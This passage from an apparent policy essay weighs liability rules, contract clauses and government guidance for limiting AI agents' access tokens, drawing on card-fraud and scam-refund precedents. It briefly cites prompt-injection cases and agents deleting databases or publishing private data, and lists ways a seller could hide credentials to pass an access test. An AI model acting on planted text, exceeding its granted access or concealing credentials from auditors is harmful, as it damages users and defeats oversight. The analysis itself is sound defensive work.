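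Neither paper gives figures for the comparison, and the countries' banks may have differed in other ways. But the case suggests a rule about proof can change behaviour as much as a rule about payment. A platform that answers a complaint by pointing to the user's click on "Allow" is in much the same position as a British bank that insisted its machines were secure.

### The US card liability shift of 2015

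A magnetic stripe gives a shop the same data at every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit card. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes counterfeiting very difficult. But the chip only helps if the bank issues a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it.

Before October 2015, the bank that issued the card generally paid for counterfeit fraud in US shops, so a shop gained little from buying a new terminal. Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* sets out who has paid since 1 October 2015:

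| Card | Shop's terminal | Who pays for counterfeit fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stripe only | Magnetic stripe only | The bank |
| Magnetic stripe only | Chip | The bank |
| Chip | Magnetic stripe only | The shop |
| Chip | Chip | The bank |

The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to investigate who was careless. The bank and the shop only need to know which card and terminal the customer used.

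Shops adopted chips quickly but not immediately. According to Visa (2018), the number of US locations that accepted them rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.1 million in December 2018, or 68% of storefronts. By June 2019 it had reached 3.7 million, or 80%, according to Visa (2019). Counterfeit fraud in early 2019 was 87% lower than in September 2015 at shops that had completed the upgrade, and 62% lower across all shops. The 62% figure better measures the effect, because some criminals probably moved from upgraded shops to the others.

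Criminals could also switch to online purchases, which the new rule didn't cover. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total fraud stayed at about $13.50 per $10,000 of card spending.

Growth in online shopping explains only part of the increase. Remote fraud rose from $15.45 to $18.71 per $10,000 spent remotely, according to slides from the Federal Reserve (2018). If the 2015 rates had continued, in-person fraud in 2016 would have been about $880 million higher and remote fraud about $800 million lower. The two changes nearly cancel out, as one would expect if criminals moved online, though the totals can't show whether the same people committed both kinds of fraud.

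Later figures for debit cards show who absorbed the growth in fraud. The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* covers banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Its percentages imply these losses:

| Fraud loss per $10,000 of debit card payments | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Banks that issued the cards | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Cardholders | Less than $0.15 | $3.84 |
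| Total | $7.80 | $17.63 |

Total losses more than doubled, but the banks' own losses hardly changed. Merchants and cardholders bore almost all of the increase, even though banks have some control over fraud because they can decline suspicious payments. The liability shift may be one reason, and the growth of online payments is probably another. For agents, a liability rule that covers one kind of access may likewise push attackers towards another. If platforms had to pay only for losses through registered integrations, for example, thieves would have more reason to look for tokens that users had pasted into configuration files.

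### The UK's refunds for payment scams

In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, perhaps by posing as a landlord who needs a deposit. The victim approves the payment, so the bank can say it only followed instructions.

Until 2024, UK payment firms refunded victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams mainly under a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed the code returned 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). Firms that had not signed returned 17%, excluding one bank that had its own refund guarantee.

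Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund most domestic transfers that consumers, very small businesses and charities were tricked into making. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and can deduct up to £100. It can refuse if the customer took too little care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to avoid the scam. The firm that received the money bears half the cost of the refund. This was the largest change, because firms that held criminals' accounts had generally paid nothing before.

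In the rule's first year, the value of these scams was £73 million lower than in 2023, a fall of about 21%. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%, and some didn't reduce it at all.

The rule applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. Firms with unusually high fraud would probably have improved somewhat anyway. But many firms told the evaluators that the rule had motivated or accelerated their new controls, such as payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money. The regulator had also begun publishing each large firm's scam figures in 2023. Firms used these figures mainly to compare themselves with others, and the evaluators found no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. This supports the earlier argument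 that buyers' choices alone put little pressure on security.

Frontier Economics found no sign that people had become careless because they could expect a refund, contrary to critics' predictions. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of care. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, and it could not have made the rest careless. Some banks also said the care requirement was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been reckless.

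The financial case for the rule is narrowly positive. Prevention and administration cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as reported ones, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the benefit is likely to be positive, since scams would probably have grown without the rule.

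Victims are better protected. The share of all scam losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* puts the share at 97% for claims within the rule. Firms had returned £316 million by the end of March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator (2026)).

### How software licences keep λ low

Software companies have mostly avoided such rules by contract. A typical licence supplies the program "as is", which means the company doesn't promise it will work safely. The licence also excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits or data, and caps any remaining liability, often at the amount the customer recently paid.

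Suppose an agent costs $20 a month and its terms cap liability at a year's fees. If the agent causes a $20,000 loss, the provider pays at most $240, so λ is no more than 1.2%. In the earlier example of launch timing, the platform would delay launch to build permissions only if it bore more than 70% of the losses. People who never accepted the terms, such as the customers of a hacked company, aren't bound by the cap. But they usually have to prove that the provider was negligent, which is hard for outsiders.

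Anderson and Moore describe a principle from legal theory that the party best able to manage a risk should be liable for it. They conclude that software vendors have passed most of their risks to others, and that the result is far from best for society.

That doesn't mean vendors should bear every loss, because users can also prevent some. Suppose an agent causes an expected loss of $10 per user each year. The vendor can reduce this by $6 by spending $2 on narrower tokens, and the user can reduce it by another $3 by spending $1 worth of time on revoking old connections. If the vendor bears a share λ of the loss, it will act if λ × 6 > 2, and the user will act if (1 − λ) × 3 > 1.

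| Maker's share of losses (λ) | Maker narrows tokens | User revokes old access | Remaining loss | Loss plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | Yes | $7 | $8 |
| 50% | Yes | Yes | $1 | $4 |
| 100% | Yes | No | $4 | $6 |

The maker and the user both take precautions only if the maker bears between a third and two-thirds of the losses. The UK rule's £100 deduction and its requirement of care also give customers a reason to take precautions, by leaving them with something to lose. The case for giving the maker a higher share is stronger when users can do little to prevent losses, as with a token whose limits they can't see. But if the maker can't reduce the losses at a reasonable cost, a high share mainly raises prices.

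### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

From 9 December 2026, the EU's Product Liability Directive will treat software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can't exclude the claim in its licence. The rules apply to products that reach the market from that date, so versions of an agent released earlier stay under the old law unless their makers substantially modify them.

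The directive covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on Germany's version of the law. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim may be able to claim from an importer or, under some conditions, an online marketplace.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm. They can recover for death and injury, including psychological harm, and for property damage of any amount (Inside Privacy, 2026). They can also claim for lost or corrupted data, unless they used it for professional purposes. Financial loss or loss of privacy alone isn't enough for a claim.

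These limits matter for agents, whose failures often involve business data, money or secrets:

| Incident | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| An agent permanently deletes someone's family photos | Covered |
| An agent turns off a home's heating and someone falls ill | Covered |
| An agent deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | Not covered, because the victim is a company |
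| Thieves use stored tokens to copy people's personal details, as in the Drift breach | Not covered unless it leads to harm of a listed kind |
| An agent publishes its owner's salary, as in the Invariant Labs demonstration | Not covered as a loss of privacy alone |

The directive would have done little for the people harmed in the best-documented cases of excess access, though victims may have claims under other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules.

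For the harms covered, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, including cybersecurity that affects safety. If the maker broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, the product is presumed defective. From December 2027, a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement for secure defaults could therefore help a victim win a claim.

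The maker also stays responsible after the sale. Januschewsky (2026) warns Austrian developers in *Neue Produkthaftung* that faulty updates and missing security updates can make the maker liable for as long as it controls the software. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the victim can recover from the maker, so a company can't avoid paying just because an attacker planted the text that misled its agent.

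A maker may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. The defence would be hard to use for prompt injection, because researchers have demonstrated such attacks many times.

### How many countries are ready

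EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany's parliament scheduled the vote on its law for 8 October (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and has since passed it. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky. A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for now.

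It will take much longer to learn whether the law changes how companies build agents, because someone must first suffer a loss from a product sold after the deadline, bring a claim and win it. Nicolas expects only court decisions to settle when a software error justifies compensation.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

An early ruling on a chatbot shows how courts may treat a company that deploys an agent. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved a small sum and doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply just as well if the chatbot had booked the wrong flight.

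It was also an easy case, because the same company ran the chatbot and sold the ticket. In the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor ran the agent, Crane created the token and Railway accepted it. Any of them could have prevented the loss, so each can argue that another should pay.

Payment law doesn't fit agents well either. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose when somebody uses their bank account without authority. It doesn't protect them against a person they gave access to until they tell the bank to stop that person's transfers. This exception makes sense when someone lends a relative a debit card and the relative overspends. A bank could argue that it also applies when a user gives an agent the same access.

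The UK's scam rule may leave a different gap. It protects consumers whom a criminal has deceived into authorising a payment. If planted text tricks an agent into paying, the consumer was never deceived and may not have approved the payment. The consumer would then have to argue that the payment was unauthorised, and the bank could reply that the consumer had authorised the agent.

### Proving which company caused the loss

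The most serious practical objection to liability for agents is that so many companies are involved that a victim can't easily find out whether the model misread a request, the platform failed to ask for approval or the integrator requested too much access.

The directive reduces this problem in several ways. If more than one company is liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. According to Reed Smith, courts must be able to order a company to present evidence in a form people can understand. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording, which might make the presumption easier to obtain.

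Platforms and integrators would then have a reason to record which token an agent used, what the token allowed and who approved it. A company that could produce this record might avoid paying for another company's mistake.

A rule like Visa's could avoid much of the dispute. For losses caused by excess access, it might look like this:

| Narrow permission available from the service | Permission the integrator requested | Who pays |
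|---|---|---|
| No | Broad | The service |
| Yes | Broad | The integrator |
| Yes | Narrow | The platform, if its agent misused the access |

Services would have a reason to create narrow scopes, and integrators would have a reason to request them. This could break the deadlock in which each waits for the other to act. GitHub's fine-grained tokens, for example, might have spread faster if integrators that still requested the broad "repo" scope had become liable for the consequences.

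A terminal either reads chips or doesn't, but people can disagree about whether a narrow enough permission was available, as Crane and Railway did. So the rule would work best for limits that anyone can check, such as whether a service offers read-only access or expiring tokens. It would also need to address tokens that users create themselves.

### Volunteers, small firms and insurance

Volunteers who write free software can't pay for the losses it causes, and many would stop if they had to. The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. A company that builds such software into its own product is liable for that product's defects, so it has a reason to check the software's defaults first. But someone who installs a volunteer project at home may have nobody to claim compensation from.

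Small commercial developers don't get that exemption. Januschewsky, who builds tools with Claude Code and plans to start testing a first public app in mid-December, thinks the directive matters more to small software firms than the EU's AI law does. Such a firm may have no lawyer, and one large claim could put it out of business. Some developers will respond by making their products safer, while others will decide not to release a useful product.

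The UK's experience is mildly reassuring on this point. The Payment Systems Regulator found no evidence that any firm had left the market because of the refund rule. But Frontier Economics examined only the first year, and payment firms are used to handling fraud and spreading its cost over many customers. A start-up with a new agent has less money and no record of past losses to use in estimating future ones.

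Insurance could help with large claims, but only if insurers can spread the risk. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so an insurer can pay for this month's crashes from everyone's premiums. Anderson and Moore pointed out that a software flaw can affect all of a program's users at once. If a flaw in a popular agent cost each of a million users $500, the insurer would face $500 million in claims in the same week. Anderson and Moore doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it liable for its software's failures.

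Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing policies cover software defects and lost data, and what they exclude. Narrow permissions would make such losses easier to insure, because a flaw in an agent that can only read calendars can't empty its users' bank accounts. If an insurer could verify a customer's token permissions, it could charge less for narrower ones, which would give the customer a reason to reduce access before a loss.

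A cap on each claim also makes the risk easier to price. The UK's limit of £85,000 still covers more than 95% of the value of eligible claims, so most victims lose nothing because of it. Legislators can also allow more time where changes are expensive. Visa gave the owners of fuel pumps and cash machines until October 2017, two years longer than shops, then postponed the date for fuel pumps to April 2021. A similar delay for small integrators would let them replace broad tokens gradually, but their users would bear the losses in the meantime.

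## What large buyers and technical standards can require

Liability applies after a loss, and courts may take years to decide who pays. A large customer can demand narrow permissions before it signs a contract, when the seller has most to gain from agreeing. The seller may then give the same permissions to all its customers, because one version is cheaper to maintain than two.

### When one buyer's condition reaches everyone

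Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank offers an agent's maker a contract worth $5 million in profit if the maker meets a security condition. The work costs $2 million. The maker can then keep a separate version for the bank, which costs another $1 million, or change the default for all its customers and lose *D* in other sales. It accepts the contract if

5 > 2 + min(1, *D*),

and changes the default for everyone if *D* < 1.

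If the bank requires tokens to expire, *D* might be $100,000, because software can renew them automatically and other customers hardly notice. Everyone then gets expiring tokens. If the bank requires read-only access by default, *D* might be $3 million, because the agent will fail at some tasks in other customers' free trials. The bank then gets a special setting, and everyone else keeps broad access. OpenClaw's "enterprise posture" is one such setting.

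One buyer with a $1 million contract can't get either condition. Three such buyers could get expiring tokens if they all asked for the same thing, but not if each wrote a version that needed separate work. A buyer also gets little if it can't test whether the supplier meets the condition or has no other supplier.

### Four earlier attempts

| Rule | Who had to act | How a buyer or assessor could check | Consequence of failing |
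|---|---|---|---|
| US government's Windows configuration, 2007 | Agencies, and sellers of software to them | Run the program on a standard computer | The program doesn't work for the buyer |
| Card industry's ban on default passwords, 2004 | Shops and others that handle card data | Try the default password | Fines, or loss of the right to take cards |
| Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act, 2020 | Federal agencies | Compare the device with federal guidelines | The agency may not buy it without a waiver |
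| US software attestations, 2022 to 2026 | Sellers of software to agencies | Read a signed form | The agency stops using the software, unless it accepts a plan to fix the gaps |

In March 2007, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to adopt standard security settings for Windows XP and Vista by February 2008. That June it recommended wording for their contracts. Under that wording, sellers had to certify that their programs worked with the standard settings and that programs for ordinary users ran without administrator rights.

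This addressed the habit Anderson had criticised in Windows NT applications. It also made excess access visible, because customers could see a program fail on a standard government computer if it required too many rights.

Agencies fell behind the plan. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2010 that none of the 24 largest had applied every setting to every relevant computer. The Air Force, which had tried a standard configuration earlier, said it could install urgent patches in days instead of weeks, which is a real security improvement if its account is accurate. The effect on other customers is harder to isolate, because developers were already writing programs that needed fewer rights because of Vista.

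The card industry's rules, known as PCI DSS, have banned vendor default passwords since the first version in December 2004. Card companies impose the rules on banks, which impose them on shops by contract. The shop therefore has to change the password, and a manufacturer can keep shipping the same one to everyone. In 2015, two security researchers reported that one maker of payment terminals had used the same default password since about 1990, and that about nine in ten of the maker's terminals they tested still had it. The maker replied that the password didn't expose card data.

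A certificate of compliance also proved less about a company's security than buyers hoped. Target, a US retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, and thieves began stealing its customers' card data two months later. Verizon, which investigates such thefts, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had examined over ten years had been fully compliant when the breach occurred. This is only weak evidence that the rules help, because investigators looking for the cause of a breach will usually find some requirement that the company missed.

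The 2020 act on connected devices grew out of a more specific 2017 bill, which would have made sellers certify that their devices had no fixed passwords for remote administration. The act instead told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines, and since December 2022 it has barred agencies from buying devices that would stop them from following those guidelines. Agencies can waive the ban, for example if they secure the device in another way. In December 2024 GAO found that some agencies had still not finished listing the connected devices they owned. An agency can't enforce a standard on devices it hasn't identified, so the law had had little practical effect at those agencies.

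### The software attestations and their reversal

The fourth attempt followed the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to software that many agencies used. A 2021 executive order called for safer software. In September 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a signed statement from each producer about how it developed its software. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, the common form for these statements was meant to standardise how the government judged its suppliers.

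The form covered practices such as protecting the systems used to build software and checking code for known flaws, but not what access the finished product would need. The maker of an agent could have signed it truthfully and still shipped an agent whose token gave it access to every mailbox in an agency.

OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, less than two years after the government released the form. Its memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), calls the old process "unproven and burdensome" and says it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. The memorandum gives no figures for the form's cost or for any breaches it prevented, so it supports "unproven" better than "burdensome". Lawyers at Wiley add in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*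 (2026) that the requirement had left contractors uncertain.

Agencies still have to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write their own assurance policies. Under the memorandum, they may keep using the form and may require a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components), but neither is compulsory.

Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the rescission as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. That weakens the government as a buyer, because a seller facing different conditions from each agency has less reason to build any of them into its standard product. But an agency buying an AI agent can now set conditions on the agent's access tokens, which the common form did not cover.

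### What JPMorgan Chase asked for and what its contracts say

In April 2025, four months before the Drift thefts, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer published *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). Like Anderson, he blamed competition between software companies for rushed products that lacked security by default. His main complaint was that OAuth connects outside services directly to a company's internal systems, which used to sit behind several layers of checks. He gave the example of an AI service that optimises calendars and holds a token with a "read only" role in the company's email. Anyone who takes over the service can read confidential messages.

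The example shows that read-only access can still be too broad, since a calendar service doesn't need to read email. Opet asked suppliers to replace annual compliance checks with continuous evidence that their controls work, and urged other companies to reject such integrations until better ones exist.

In his letter, Chase's CISO didn't specify what a better integration would require, such as a limit on how long a token may last. CSO Online's *Chase CISO condemns the security of the industry's SaaS offerings* reported that analysts were perplexed about what he wanted.

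The bank's contracts are a better guide to what it can enforce. JPMorganChase's *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022) sets out controls that every supplier must have, but states them "in a general manner" and accepts several ways of meeting each. Eight months after the letter, the bank listed that year's changes to the controls in JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025). Suppliers must now

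- trace each account to an individual user and share no accounts,
- collect security logs in one system, protect them from tampering and keep them for a defined period,
- maintain a bill of materials for all their software.

None of the changes mentions OAuth scopes, token lifetimes or AI agents. Suppliers need a policy for issuing "passwords and other secrets", which could include tokens, but the changes don't specify how much access a secret may give. One revision removed "privileges" from a clause about secure configurations, leaving only "least functionality". Unchanged clauses may still include least privilege.

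The rule about traceable accounts also fits agents badly. If an agent runs on an employee's credentials, every action traces to that employee, who may not have known about it. In a separate letter to AI suppliers, Ian Fox of the bank's sourcing team asks for record keeping and human oversight so that the bank can meet its duties under AI laws. He leaves suppliers to decide what to record.

### Why buyers don't ask for more

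The bank is probably more demanding than most customers. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But about a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than named any other option.

Among the same respondents, 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Sixty-two percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

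Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made an agent useful. He said organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes". Illumio sells tools for containing attacks, so he has a commercial interest in this view, but his account matches what happened when OpenClaw narrowed its default. A security team may want a strict clause in the contract while the department that will use the agent wants it to work on the first day.

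### What governments and NIST advise

The most detailed public advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA (2026), a co-author, announced it on 30 April. The agencies tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

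They illustrate the danger with an invented company whose agent handles purchasing. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent access to the finance system, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action came through the trusted agent.

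Several of the recommendations would make good contract terms:

- limit access to the exact resources, operations and times that a task needs,
- replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends,
- check authorization at every request instead of once at the start,
- allow only approved versions of approved tools,
- record tool use in a form people can read, where the agent can't alter it,
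- stop agents from changing their own privileges.

The guidance suggests that buyers consult the design advice when choosing agents, but it is not binding and sets no numerical threshold for products to meet. It also tells organisations to give an agent the minimum access it needs for its task, without explaining how to determine that minimum.

NIST has been more open about this gap. In its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It also asks how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and whether permissions should change when the agent gains a new tool.

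The paper proposes a project to build working examples from commercial products and existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, and to produce a practice guide for organisations. One of the standards, Next Generation Access Control, represents users, data and policies as a connected graph, so that an event can change what an agent may do. Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* says the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and describes the project as still planned.

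NIST staff have since begun a series of articles on the subject. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) set out design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

Work on tokens in general is further along. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, explains that they advise agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. A buyer could make such advice binding on a seller by copying it into their contract.

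### What is binding today

| Source | Bearing on agents' permissions | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Card industry rules | Least privilege for application accounts; logs kept for 12 months | Binding by contract on companies that handle card data |
| JPMorganChase's supplier requirements | Traceable accounts and protected logs | Binding by contract on its suppliers |
| OMB's January 2026 memorandum | An inventory and a policy suited to each agency's risks | Binding on US agencies, not on sellers |
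| Joint guidance of April 2026 | Narrow access, expiring credentials and readable logs | Advice |
| NIST's token guidelines | Issuing, verifying and revoking tokens | Advice to agencies and cloud providers |
| NIST's agent identity project | Worked examples for organisations | Planned; advice |

The card industry's rule on application accounts became compulsory on 31 March 2025. It covers any agent that a shop allows into systems that hold card data. Of these requirements, it is the closest to a binding rule on over-privilege, but an assessor still has to judge which privileges the application needs, which is much harder than checking that logs are kept for 12 months.

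MCP compliance doesn't give a buyer the missing permission controls, because the protocol doesn't require tokens to expire and lets developers decide what audit logs contain, as the NSA points out.

### A clause that a buyer could test

The Windows configuration suggests a way to write a better condition. The buyer controls the environment, and the seller has to prove that its product works there with few rights. A company can do the same with an agent by issuing the credentials itself, for example through an identity provider that supports MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization, and refusing any agent that won't run on them. A short clause might read:

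A large buyer's contract can require the agent to request only read access when it first connects to a service, limited to the folders or projects the buyer selects. An administrator must switch on each further permission separately, and every access token must expire within one hour. The seller must log each request with the agent, the user, the permission and the operation. The agent must not be able to change the log, and the buyer must be able to export it for 12 months. The seller must also list every service that does not support these limits, and the agent may not connect to those services unless the buyer agrees in writing. The buyer may repeat the acceptance test after any update and withhold payment until the product passes.

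For the acceptance test, the buyer creates an account with two folders and approves read access to the first. It then sends three requests directly to the service with the agent's token: read a file in the second folder, delete a file in the first, and, after 61 minutes, read a file in the first. The service must refuse all three. Finally, the buyer compares the seller's log with the service's own record.

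The test doesn't involve the language model, so a persuasive answer or a lucky run can't affect the result, and two engineers who disagree about agents should still get the same one. The buyer doesn't have to predict what the agent will need, because the clause specifies only what access the agent starts with and who can widen it.

### How a seller could pass without reducing the risk

A seller could meet every term and leave its customers almost as exposed as before:

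- It could keep a permanent renewal credential next to the one-hour token. A thief who reached the store, as the attackers did at Drift, would take both and keep creating new tokens.
- It could give the agent a second credential that the buyer never sees. The token in the test can't delete files, but a tool called "tidy up" asks the seller's server to delete them with administrator rights.
- Its setup guide could tell administrators to switch on all 12 permissions before first use. Each switch is separate, and most people will follow the guide.
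- It could log so much that nobody finds the important entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents' logs are often huge and repetitive.

The buyer can close some of these gaps. It can require the seller to disclose every credential, including those that renew others, and to store renewal credentials separately. It can also turn off the delete permission, ask the agent through the normal interface to delete a file, and check whether the file is still there. This kind of test would catch the hidden administrator credential if the buyer happened to request an operation that used it.

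The setup guide is harder to deal with, because the customer's own administrator grants the excess access. The card industry had the reverse problem. The seller supplied the unsafe setting, and the shop had to correct it. In both cases the contract put a duty on one party, but the other could undo the protection.

Frequent testing can also be expensive. If a full test takes two days of an engineer's time at $1,000 a day, and the seller updates the agent every week, testing every update would cost $104,000 a year. A bank could afford that for an important system, but a small firm couldn't. An automated test shared by several buyers would cost each far less. NIST did something similar for the Windows configuration by defining a common format for automatic checks and validating the scanning tools that used it.

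### Agents that nobody buys in bulk

Someone who connects an agent to a personal mailbox accepts the terms or doesn't use the product. OpenClaw has no seller to bargain with. NIST's project starts with organisations because they have more control over their agents, and may cover agents for individuals later.

Individuals get advice instead. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told them to limit agents to low-risk tasks, avoid granting broad access, and review what agents do. Even large companies with security staff often fail to take these precautions.

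Home users also benefit when a large buyer gets a service to create a narrower permission. If a bank persuaded a mail provider to offer a scope for calendar invitations alone, a volunteer project could request it too. The project's developers would still have to make that scope the default.

A requirement that works in contracts can also become law, much as the UK's ban on shared passwords grew out of a voluntary guideline and the standard ETSI EN 303 645. Requirements such as expiring tokens and read-only first connections could become law in a similar way once buyers show that sellers can meet them and inspectors can check them.
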